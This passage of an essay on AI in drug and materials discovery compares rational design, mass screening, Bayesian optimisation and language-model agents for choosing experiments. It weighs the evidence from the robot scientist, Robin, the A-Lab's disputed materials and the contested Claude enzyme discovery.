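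Vertex's early work on the immune system ran into a different problem, which Barry Werth describes in *The Billion-Dollar Molecule* (1994), a book he researched inside the company. The drug FK506 prevents the rejection of transplanted organs but is toxic. It binds to a protein called FKBP, and Vertex wanted to design a safer molecule that fitted the same protein. But blocking FKBP does not by itself suppress the immune system. Academic researchers reported in 1991 that FK506 and FKBP form a complex that blocks another protein, calcineurin, so a molecule could fit FKBP perfectly and still have no useful effect. This programme did not produce a drug, although Vertex's HIV protease programme did.

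BioCryst had a similar disappointment with peldesine, which it designed to block an enzyme that certain immune cells need. Children born without the enzyme lack working versions of these cells, which is unusually good evidence for a drug target. But in a late-stage trial against a skin lymphoma, a peldesine cream did no better than a placebo.

### The turn to mass screening

While the designers waited for structures, screening became much more efficient. O'Connor recalls that in the early 1980s Eli Lilly and the Tokyo laboratory of Bristol-Myers each tested 5,000 to 10,000 fermentation samples a year, in perhaps ten assays. By 1990 Merck claimed to be screening up to 40,000 samples a year in as many as 60 assays. O'Connor mainly credits the 96-well plate, a plastic tray that lets one person or robot run 96 small tests together, followed by pipettes that fill several wells at once. He estimates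 that a typical company could handle 5 to 50 times as many samples as a decade earlier, with slightly fewer staff for each screen. At that rate, even the most pessimistic odds quoted in the industry, one success in 50,000, were no longer daunting.

O'Connor's best example is the race to block endothelin, a natural peptide, first reported in 1988, that powerfully raises blood pressure. Medicinal chemists tried variations on the peptide, with little success. The rational designers needed the receptor's structure, but no one had crystallised it when he wrote. Meanwhile several companies were, in his words, "screening everything in sight". In May 1991 Merck's Japanese partner Banyu reported a blocker from a fermentation broth, while the designers still had no structure.

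O'Connor was speaking at a conference on laboratory automation, and he chose a comparison in which structure-based design could not be used. Such cases were common, though, because many important receptors were extremely hard to crystallise. Screening requires a supply of the target but not knowledge of its structure. He was confident that "given a year, we can supply a novel lead for almost any target", where a lead is a compound that binds well enough for chemists to start improving it, but he immediately added that he could not promise a useful lead.

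In the endothelin race, medicinal chemists, designers and screeners were all looking for a molecule that acted on a target somebody had already chosen. A company that moved money from design to screening changed how it searched, but it kept much the same proxy, with the same predictive validity.

Companies kept using protein structures, but they increasingly used screening to find a lead and crystallography to improve it. Chrencik and colleagues report that in 1992 Merck helped to found a consortium of drug companies that built its own powerful X-ray facility, and that robots later raised the number of crystallisation experiments from dozens to thousands a day. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many structures without a crystal. In *Structure-based drug design*, van Montfort and Workman (2017) count more than 30 compounds that reached human trials from one branch of the method, in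 which chemists start with very small molecules and use structures to enlarge them. Three cancer drugs from that branch had won FDA approval.

### What better selection did not change

Drugs did not become more likely to succeed in human trials. According to the summary of Scannell's argument in Lubroth's interview, clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years, but Scannell and Bosley say the rates have worsened since the 1970s.

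For the early 1990s, this is weak evidence about rational design. The method received 5 to 10% of discovery budgets, so designed drugs could have succeeded twice as often as the rest and barely changed the industry's average. The later record is harder for the method's supporters to explain, because by then most large companies used structures routinely. Those companies were also moving into harder diseases, which could have hidden a gain, but probably not all of a gain large enough to transform the industry.

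On a pessimistic reading, intelligent selection solved the problem of binding a target but did not improve the choice of target. The individual drugs mostly fit this reading. Captopril and dorzolamide inhibit enzymes whose importance doctors had already seen in patients, and the antiviral drugs inhibit enzymes that the virus needs. The FKBP project had good structural science but a mistaken idea of what the target did. However, this is a short list of famous cases, and companies had reasons to prefer proven targets whatever method they used, so the pattern cannot show that design fails on unproven ones.

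Defenders of AI selection can reply that the 1980s did not give design a fair test because the tools were so weak. O'Connor reports that simulating HIV protease over 100 picoseconds, a ten-billionth of a second, took 90 hours on a Cray supercomputer. In the 1990s, programs that test how molecules fit a binding site could handle only about 100 compounds at a time, and they treated both protein and drug as rigid, although proteins constantly flex. Green points out that an iPhone 12 is 5,000 times faster than the Cray-2, the model Lilly had bought. He adds that one of the better methods for calculating how a small chemical change affects binding dates from 1987 and has only recently become usable.

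This reply explains why the designers lost the race to the screeners better than it explains what happened in patients. With today's computers, Vertex could have found a tighter binder for FKBP in a fraction of the time, but it would still have had the wrong idea about how FK506 worked. It is also not obvious that a lack of computing power held back the best projects. Green describes a recent cancer programme in which software generated 8 billion possible compounds and chemists made 78 of them in 10 months before they had a candidate for human trials. Cushman and Ondetti made about 60 compounds in a year and a half, using a hypothetical picture of the enzyme. The modern candidate had to meet many more requirements and may have been much harder to find, but the comparison suggests that good chemists could get far by thinking when they had a proven target and a reliable assay.

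The better defence is that selection in the 1980s and early 1990s covered too few properties. Earlier researchers who tested compounds in animals had covered several at once, intentionally or not. Ratti and Trist (2001) note that absorption and metabolism strongly affected how many active molecules those tests found, since a compound that never reached the right tissue looked inactive. Tests on isolated proteins removed that filter, so the renin chemists could perfect the binding of molecules that the body could hardly absorb. *Changing Paradigms in Drug Discovery* (2004) calls absorption, metabolism and related properties "the new bottleneck". Software that weighs ten properties together would avoid some of these dead ends, which is a real advantage over the design methods of the 1980s.

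But the industry has already partly tested this too. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* records that one programme began adding fast tests of absorption, metabolism and toxicity in 1995 and had made the first two a full part of its discovery cycle by 1999. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to get from a target to approval, so compounds that benefited from such tests should have started reaching the market around 2010, roughly when the number of drugs per dollar stopped falling. The timing may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if broader selection helped somewhat. If narrow selection had been the main problem, we would expect a steep rise in drugs per dollar, which has not happened.

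Renin and FKBP are probably the best guide to what AI could add. Chemists could have found that renin inhibitors were poorly absorbed by measuring absorption early, and a program that used those measurements could have steered them elsewhere. The problem with FKBP was that nobody had yet done the experiment that revealed calcineurin's role. An AI system might have proposed that experiment, but only if its makers had asked it to question the target instead of searching for molecules that fit it.

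## Choosing the next experiment

Cushman and Ondetti chose each compound by reasoning about an enzyme whose structure nobody had seen. Active learning turns that kind of choice into a calculation that a computer can repeat after every result. Researchers can compare its choices with those made by human judgement, a simple rule or chance.

### Scoring experiments before running them

Suppose a laboratory wants the highest yield from a chemical reaction and can vary the temperature, the acidity and several concentrations. It runs a few experiments and fits a statistical model to the results. For each untried set of conditions, the model gives a predicted yield, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a model based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar yields, so σ is small near earlier experiments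 and large far from them.

An acquisition function then combines μ and σ into one score for each possible experiment. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to its data, refits the model and starts again. When the aim is to find the best conditions, researchers call this procedure Bayesian optimisation. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed closed-loop laboratories for chemistry and materials and found that almost all use it.

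One popular acquisition function is expected improvement. If f* is the best yield so far, then

EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − f*) ÷ σ

Φ(z) is the probability that the new experiment beats f*, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The Φ term favours conditions with a high predicted yield, and the φ term favours conditions whose yield is uncertain, because it could turn out much higher than predicted. Their sum is the average gain over f*, counting any result below f* as zero gain.

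Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for one set of conditions, with a standard deviation of 1, and 65% for another, with a standard deviation of 12. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for the safe choice and 2.7 for the risky one. The computer therefore picks the risky conditions, although their predicted yield is below the current best, because they have about a one in ten chance of yielding over 80%. If the yield turns out low, the standard deviation shrinks in that region and the safe choice will probably come next. Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted yield and picks the conditions with the highest total.

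Both rules optimize the measured score, so if the score is a proxy, the improvement in the outcome still depends on ρ.

### How much waiting for a result saves

A bacteriologist might have 1,024 doses of an antibiotic, in rising order, and want the lowest one that stops a culture from growing. She knows that the highest dose works. If she always tests the middle of the remaining doses, each result rules out half of them, so ten tests in sequence will find the answer. But each culture has to grow overnight, so this takes ten days. She could instead test the 1,023 uncertain doses at once and have the answer the next day.

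She can also compromise. On the first day she tests 31 evenly spaced doses, which divide the range into 32 blocks of 32. On the second day she tests the 31 uncertain doses in the right block. In general, a round of k tests divides the remaining range by k + 1, which gives these options:

| Days | Tests per day | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

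Waiting once for results saves 961 tests, and waiting eight more times saves only 52 more. A laboratory with robots can therefore get most of the benefit of learning by running a few rounds of moderate size.

If the candidates are 1,024 unrelated compounds instead of doses, and exactly one works, a failed test rules out one compound but doesn't help choose among the rest. A sequential search takes about 512 tests on average, whether the order is chosen by a chemist, by a Gaussian process or at random. The screening robots of the 1990s were the right tool for this kind of problem, because testing all the compounds at once wastes only the tests that a sequential search would have skipped after finding the one that works.

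Outside knowledge can still shorten the search. If the literature shows that the compound must belong to a particular family of 100 compounds, the average falls to about 50 tests. Language models may provide such knowledge before the laboratory has run any tests.

Most real problems lie between the doses and the compounds. Similar molecules tend to behave similarly, but one small change can ruin a drug. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments Bayesian optimisation needed rose in proportion to the steepness of the target peak. As the peak gets narrower, fewer experiments land close enough to hint at where it is.

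Automation and learning also conflict. Robots mainly let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, and they don't make cells grow faster. A laboratory that runs one large batch gets many results but only one chance to learn from them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate at almost no cost, often immediately. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. They are also noisy, and one wrong reading early in the antibiotic search would lead the bacteriologist to search the wrong half of the range.

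### A robot that eliminated hypotheses

Ross King and his colleagues ran one of the earliest physical tests of automated selection and included two reference strategies for comparison. Their robot had to work out which yeast genes code for which enzymes in the pathway that makes three amino acids. It used yeast strains that each lacked one gene and could not grow without help, and added nutrients to see which ones restored growth. In an example from Craven (2009), *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, one strain grew when given prephenate but not when given chorismate, so the missing enzyme must be the one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

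The robot's software kept a list of hypotheses, each linking a gene to an enzyme, with a probability for each. For every possible experiment, it calculated how likely the strain was to grow and which hypotheses would remain after each outcome, then estimated the cost of eliminating all but one of those. It ran the experiment with the lowest expected total cost. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains that finding the cheapest sequence of experiments is computationally intractable, so the software used an approximation. The logic resembles that of the antibiotic search, except that the tests have different prices.

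According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, combining eight genes with nine nutrients, used singly or in pairs, gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The robot had five rounds of two days each. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King's team reported that intelligent selection cut costs threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. The science news site Hayadan reports that the hundredfold saving refers to the cost of reaching 70% accuracy, and that the final accuracies were 79.5% for intelligent selection, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice.

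Much of the hundredfold saving comes from the wide range of nutrient prices. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, and one in five of the possible experiments used it. Random selection will probably include it at least once in five rounds, while any rule based on price will avoid it. The threefold saving over choosing the cheapest experiment first is therefore a better measure of what the reasoning about hypotheses added.

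King's team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The robot did not differ significantly from the best of them in the number of rounds it needed. So in 2004 automated selection matched a good human on a small problem whose answers biologists already knew, even though about a quarter of the growth readings were wrong.

### Acceleration factors and what they are measured against

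Since then, enough closed-loop laboratories have compared their algorithms with other methods to give a rough distribution of acceleration factors. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which tried to benchmark performance. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be higher with more variables to adjust, because random sampling loses efficiency faster than model-guided search as variables are added.

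A sixfold median gain is useful, but it is small compared with past changes in drug discovery's throughput. These benchmarks do not show that the gain carries over to compound libraries. If it did, a laboratory that tested ten thousand compounds would get the same result as one that screened sixty thousand blindly. With a ρ of 0.4, the true value of its top-scoring compound would rise by about as much as if it had screened the same ten thousand compounds blindly and raised ρ to 0.44.

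The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for a metal film with high conductivity and a low processing temperature. The optimiser needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. Like most of the survey's examples, the search used a model or table built from earlier measurements. Only seven of the survey's 33 factors come from new physical experiments for both strategies. Simulated searches are easy to repeat, but they limit the algorithm to conditions that someone already thought worth measuring. Published factors may also be too high because a laboratory whose optimiser did no better than chance has little reason to report the result.

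A more common objection is that the reference strategies are weak. 25 of the 33 cases compared the optimiser with random sampling or an evenly spread design, and Adesiji and colleagues themselves call random sampling "comparatively inefficient". In the antibiotic example, halving the range each time has an acceleration factor of 102 compared with testing every uncertain dose, but only about 6 compared with two rounds of 31 doses each, which anyone could plan on paper.

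The measured saving also depends on the target result. In one search for tough 3D-printed structures, the optimiser needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid to match the grid's best result. The factor rose to 56 when the target was the optimiser's own best result. The choice of statistical model can also change the factor, which was 2, 4 or 8 on one toughness problem, depending on the model.

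Comparisons with people answer the objection more directly, but there are few of them. In one where synthesis temperature was the only variable, human experts took 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser took ten, an acceleration factor of 1.3. In a harder test, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser worked on the same reaction, with ten dimensions to explore. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions in the data set, which none of the chemists did. So the objection reduces the size of the gain but does not remove it, at least when there are too many variables for a person to keep track of.

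Whether random sampling is too weak a baseline also depends on the claim being tested. It is a fair stand-in for a robot screening a fixed library, so it suits the claim that blind screening wasted experiments. But the chemists who then improved the hits were already choosing which experiments to run, so an estimate of what AI would add to a real drug project should compare AI with those chemists rather than with random sampling.

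Adesiji and colleagues also compared the optimisers' results with those of random sampling after the same number of experiments. The optimisers' lead was largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank, because random sampling keeps finding better conditions while the optimiser has little left to find. Good selection and high throughput are therefore partial substitutes, and a laboratory that can run nearly every possible experiment gains little from choosing well.

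### How language models choose

Researchers using an agent built on a language model describe the experiment in words, add the results so far and ask for the next batch. The agent usually has no acquisition function. In one common format, the model writes a reflection on the results, then a research plan, then a list of candidates to test. It draws on the scientific literature in its training data, so its choices can be good before there are any results.

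A stated hypothesis also has the practical advantage that scientists can read it and object to it, and it can include options that were not on the original list. A language model can suggest an ingredient that nobody entered, while a Gaussian process that tunes a recipe is limited to the ingredients it was given. But a convincing explanation does not prove that earlier results influenced the choice of experiment.

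Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether LLM agents use experimental results to choose the next experiment. In each of five rounds, the agents chose 128 genes to test for an effect on a given cell trait. Some agents received the true results, and others received results randomly reassigned among the genes. In a search for genes that affect an immune signal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59.4 relevant genes on average with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Across the models and data sets, shuffling did not consistently reduce performance. The agents were apparently choosing genes from what they had learned in training and making little or no use of the results.

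Those models are old now, and newer ones do better. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, replayed 20 CRISPR screens, experiments that disable genes one at a time to see which ones matter for some behaviour of a cell. Each method chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, about 5% of the total. The team at the biotechnology company Genentech compared how many relevant genes each method found with the number that random choice would be expected to find:

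| Method | Relevant genes found, as a multiple of random choice |
|---|---|
| BioBO, a Bayesian optimiser | 2.59 |
| Genes that earlier screens flagged most often | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without seeing results | 4.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with results | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with results | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer, trained on 1,349 earlier screens | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

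Feedback now helps only a little. Gemini kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over random choice when it was given no results. The language models did best in the early rounds and then levelled off. Within each screen, their choices covered a narrower range of biology than those of AssayFormer, which Genentech had trained to adjust its choices to results. The best method used a language model for the early rounds and AssayFormer for the later ones.

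BioBO's weak result also shows how much the choice of reference matters. It did worse than a fixed list of the genes that most often turned up in earlier screens, which involves no learning during the search. That list is less useful than its score suggests, because 99% of the genes it found were ones that cells commonly need to survive. The test screens date from after 2021, so some of their results could have been in the language models' training data. If so, the replay would overstate how well they would do on a screen that nobody has run.

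In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) separated the choice of experiments from a language model's other abilities. They replayed 36 data sets in which scientists had changed a protein one amino acid at a time and measured each variant. The software started with 96 measurements and added 96 in each of six rounds, a realistic number for a small laboratory. Claude Opus 5 could revise the statistical model that predicted the measurements, the rule for selecting the next ones, or both.

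On a scale from 0 to 1 for finding the best variants, random selection scored 0.349 and a fixed upper-confidence-bound rule scored 0.383. Letting Opus 5 control the selection rule gave a score of 0.377, no detectable improvement on the fixed rule. Keeping the fixed rule and having Opus 5 revise the statistical model raised the score to 0.406. Updating its advice after every round gave no detectable benefit over a single recommendation at the start. The data were too limited to show that the two were equally good, and Opus 5 was adjusting a rule rather than naming individual variants, so better selection by other means remains possible.

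A language model should lose the advantage of its prior knowledge when a problem is stripped of meaning. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested this on a mathematical function, with a prompt that gave no hint of the function's structure. Two standard methods, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, approached the answer steadily, while agents running on Llama 3.3, an older model, jumped around and took longer. The title of *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) makes the opposite claim for chemistry. The two are compatible because ingredient names carry information that a model can use.

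Many developers now combine language models with Bayesian optimisation. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes hybrids that beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when a language model suggests the early experiments, although in some settings the language model did as well or better alone. It also notes that one promising evaluation used only synthetic functions. Using the language model early makes sense because knowledge from the literature is most valuable before there are results, and the statistical model improves as results come in.

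### Thirty thousand recipes for a protein

The comparisons of language models above used recorded data or artificial functions. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 choose real experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken bacteria instead of living cells. The extract needs DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, energy sources and building blocks. GPT-5 designed mixtures to minimise the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, and Ginkgo's robots tested 78 mixtures on each plate, with four copies of each mixture.

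In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 36,000 mixtures in six months, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. (The two months in Scientific American's account cover only the last three rounds.) Each reaction took about 20 hours, so running the main rounds one mixture at a time would have taken 67 years. Large batches were unavoidable, but they meant that the results of one round could change the next only five times.

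The 40% saving is relative to a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory, which cost $698 per gram according to its published figures. The best new recipe cost $422. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the experimental protocol fixed both at lower levels, cutting the extract from 30% to 25% of the mixture and the DNA from 8.7 to 5 nanomolar. The reported prices and yields imply that the cost of a litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. Roughly five-sixths of that drop came from the lower extract and DNA levels, which GPT-5 did not choose. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because its mixtures produced 27% more protein per litre despite containing less extract and DNA.

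Ginkgo's staff also contributed to that yield. After the first round, they changed several stock solutions because results varied too much between repeat tests. Before the fourth round, they improved the extract and switched to a different DNA design. In that round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing Jewett's recipe. Performance then rose sharply, but nobody can tell how much each of these changes contributed because they happened together. The staff also wrote the robots' protocols and bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested.

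GPT-5's suggestions are the best evidence that it chose intelligently. Before it had access to the paper or the internet, it identified the ready-made building blocks of RNA as a major expense and proposed cheaper precursors, some of which were central to the savings in Jewett's recipe. The evidence that it could rank its own designs is weaker. A second language model scored the designs in the first three rounds, but the best mixtures included both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The team dropped the scoring for the next two rounds, and costs kept falling.

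The number of tests makes it even harder to judge how much selection contributed. Optimisers have their largest lead over random sampling at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, which would be at most 1,000 experiments for a recipe with 50 adjustable ingredients. GPT-5 had almost 30 times that many. A simpler method might also have found a cheap recipe by then, but Smith and colleagues compared their results with Jewett's recipe rather than with those of a simpler method.

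OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". The experiment is an odd example, since it had few iterations and very large batches, and its biggest improvement coincided with better materials and more information. The paper had still not been through peer review in June 2026, according to *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, an NPR story republished by Yellowstone Public Radio. Ginkgo's founders told NPR that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints.

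The team also tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six reached levels visible in a standard gel test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The amount of green protein directly measured success only for people who wanted that protein, and was a proxy for how well a recipe would make others.

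## Interpreting results and forming hypotheses

GPT-5 chose the mixtures in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment, but Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions when repeat tests disagreed too much. A Gaussian process can allow for noisy readings, but it can't show that a stock solution is causing the noise or that green protein may be a poor guide to other proteins. Those conclusions require interpretation, which includes spotting artefacts (readings caused by the equipment or method rather than the thing under study) and proposing a new question or assay.

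### Analysis, explanation and revision

Suppose one of James Black's compounds barely lowered an animal's stomach acid. Data analysis turns the raw readings into a finding, such as a fall of 5%, give or take 4 percentage points. Another analyst can check the finding by reanalyzing the same readings.

Explanations are harder to check. Weak binding and a short stay in the bloodstream would explain the acid readings equally well, so someone has to run a different experiment to tell them apart, such as measuring how much of the compound is still in the blood.

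Revising the hypothesis means changing the general explanation, for example by deciding that a certain chemical group makes compounds leave the blood quickly. Checking the new explanation means seeing whether it correctly predicts how untested compounds behave.

Choosing an experiment that sharply separates two explanations can save a lot of work. Suppose the explanations are equally likely at first, and a routine test comes out positive 80% of the time under one and 40% under the other. Each positive result doubles the odds in favour of the first, and each negative result cuts them to a third. If the first explanation is true, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about nine tests on average. A test that comes out positive 95% of the time under one explanation and 5% under the other gives odds of 19 to 1 after a single result. King's yeast robot could look for such tests because software could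 list all its hypotheses, but drug researchers often don't have the right explanation on their list.

AI is easiest to trust with data analysis, because people can check its work against the same data without running a new experiment. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw files from two kinds of instrument that chemists use to identify compounds and measure their purity. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the model interpreted them in 23 and 19 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%.

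### Robin and a treatment for blindness

Robin, a system of AI agents, has attempted analysis, explanation and revision in one project. It comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of irreversible blindness. They described Robin's first result in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), and *Nature* published the full paper in May 2026.

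An agent called Crow searched the literature, and Robin used its findings to hypothesize that patients would benefit from more phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. Phagocytosis is the process by which these cells swallow and digest debris, including worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells. The hypothesis also suggested an assay, in which researchers add a drug to the cells and measure how much the cells swallow. A second agent, Falcon, evaluated candidate drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The data-analysis agent, Finch, found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis in cultured cells.

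Robin then proposed measuring the cells' RNA to see which genes the compound affected. Finch found increased activity in ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of the cell. Robin also used the results of the first round of drug tests to propose a second set of candidates. Ripasudil performed best of these in the same assay. It is also a ROCK blocker, and doctors already use it to treat glaucoma.

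*AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, an article from the policy think tank ITIF, reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. Rodriques and his colleagues say that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main figures, while people carried out the physical experiments. People also chose the disease and built the workflow.

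The data analysis has the best support. Human analysts who worked from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. But on benchmark tests, Finch scored 47.9% in biostatistics and only 15.3% in bioinformatics. Robin's makers attribute the gap to the longer chains of mechanistic reasoning in bioinformatics. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, so a version built on current models would probably score higher.

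The explanation is less certain. Y-27632 raised both ABCA1 activity and phagocytosis, but that does not show that one caused the other. A researcher could test this by blocking the ABCA1 pump and checking whether the extra phagocytosis disappears.

The revised hypothesis passed a test when ripasudil, a new candidate, worked in the assay. The prediction was fairly safe, though, since ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as the earlier hit. Robin's makers accept that this was not a "move-37" moment, meaning a leap as unexpected as the AlphaGo program's famous move in a 2016 game of Go. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, one of them, Andrew White, welcomes comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they mean people find it believable.

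The *Nature* version includes a bolder proposal, an experimental drug called KL001 that would increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody had given KL001 to people or, as far as Robin's makers know, proposed it for this disease. Robin's makers also report validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue rather than from a long-established cell line. This strengthens the laboratory evidence, but it is still evidence from cells in a dish. The proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight in dry AMD, or how well the phagocytosis score predicts that effect.

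Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, described in *Nature* the same week, is a more general system built on Gemini 2.0. It proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, some of which looked promising in cell lines. It also proposed new targets for liver fibrosis and genetic mechanisms behind antibiotic resistance. Robin is the more useful case here because its makers have described each round of the loop. Neither system has shown a benefit in patients.

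### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley made samples and interpreted the results without waiting for a person. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. An algorithm used the X-ray pattern to determine whether the lab had made its target material, and changed the recipe if it had not. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Human intervention raised the total to 43.

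Chemists usually identify a crystal in a powder by Rietveld refinement, in which they calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match is necessary but does not prove that the structure is right, because different structures can give nearly the same pattern. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They thought the algorithm had misidentified most of them, and that the few it had identified correctly were already known.

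The most common problem was disorder. Suppose a computer predicts a new crystal in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. In the furnace, the two metals may instead spread randomly over the same positions, producing a material that chemists already know. The ordered version should often have extra peaks in its X-ray pattern, but these can be too faint to see because iron and chromium have similar numbers of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contained no disordered compounds, so a target could look new even if chemists already knew its disordered form.

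The A-Lab had mainly looked for evidence that the target was present. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material should also try to explain the pattern with known compounds, including leftover ingredients, and accept a new one only if it fits better. The mistake matters more in a closed loop, because a false success ends the search for that target.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do with its samples. This is a fair description of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty.

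In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this re-analysis. The A-Lab's success rate is still a little over 60%, which is impressive for automated synthesis.

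So the team gave up the claim of novelty but mostly stood by its identifications, although Leeman and colleagues had rejected both. Reanalyzing the same patterns may not settle the cases where ordered and disordered crystals look alike, which need another kind of measurement.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Noticing something no one asked about is a valuable part of interpretation. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had done this. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

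Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for them and picked out 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a series of DNA repeats next to the genes for an unusual reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in Anthropic's own report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that this is useful because ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and misses anomalies outside that list, and human experts can't look at billions of sequences.

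Within days, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his unpublished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen described essentially the same system. He had found the enzymes in 2022 and uploaded drafts of his work to Claude. He told CNN, in a story republished as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had guided the search to a greater extent than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to a Russian news report, The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

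The public evidence does not settle how much of the discovery was Claude's. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agent reached its conclusion, but they can't show everything the model learned in training, or how much expertise went into choosing this family of enzymes. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A better test of autonomy would be to have outsiders write the instructions and run the agents on newly collected sequences that no one had studied.

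Mestre's claim makes the pattern more likely to be real, since two groups found it, but weakens Anthropic's claim to have found it first. The two sides also disagree about what they found. Anthropic emphasises the resemblance to CRISPR and says early experiments suggest the system could be programmable. Mestre says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that the enzymes are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template, and are nothing like CRISPR. Anthropic says the system's function is unknown, so only further laboratory work can settle the disagreement.

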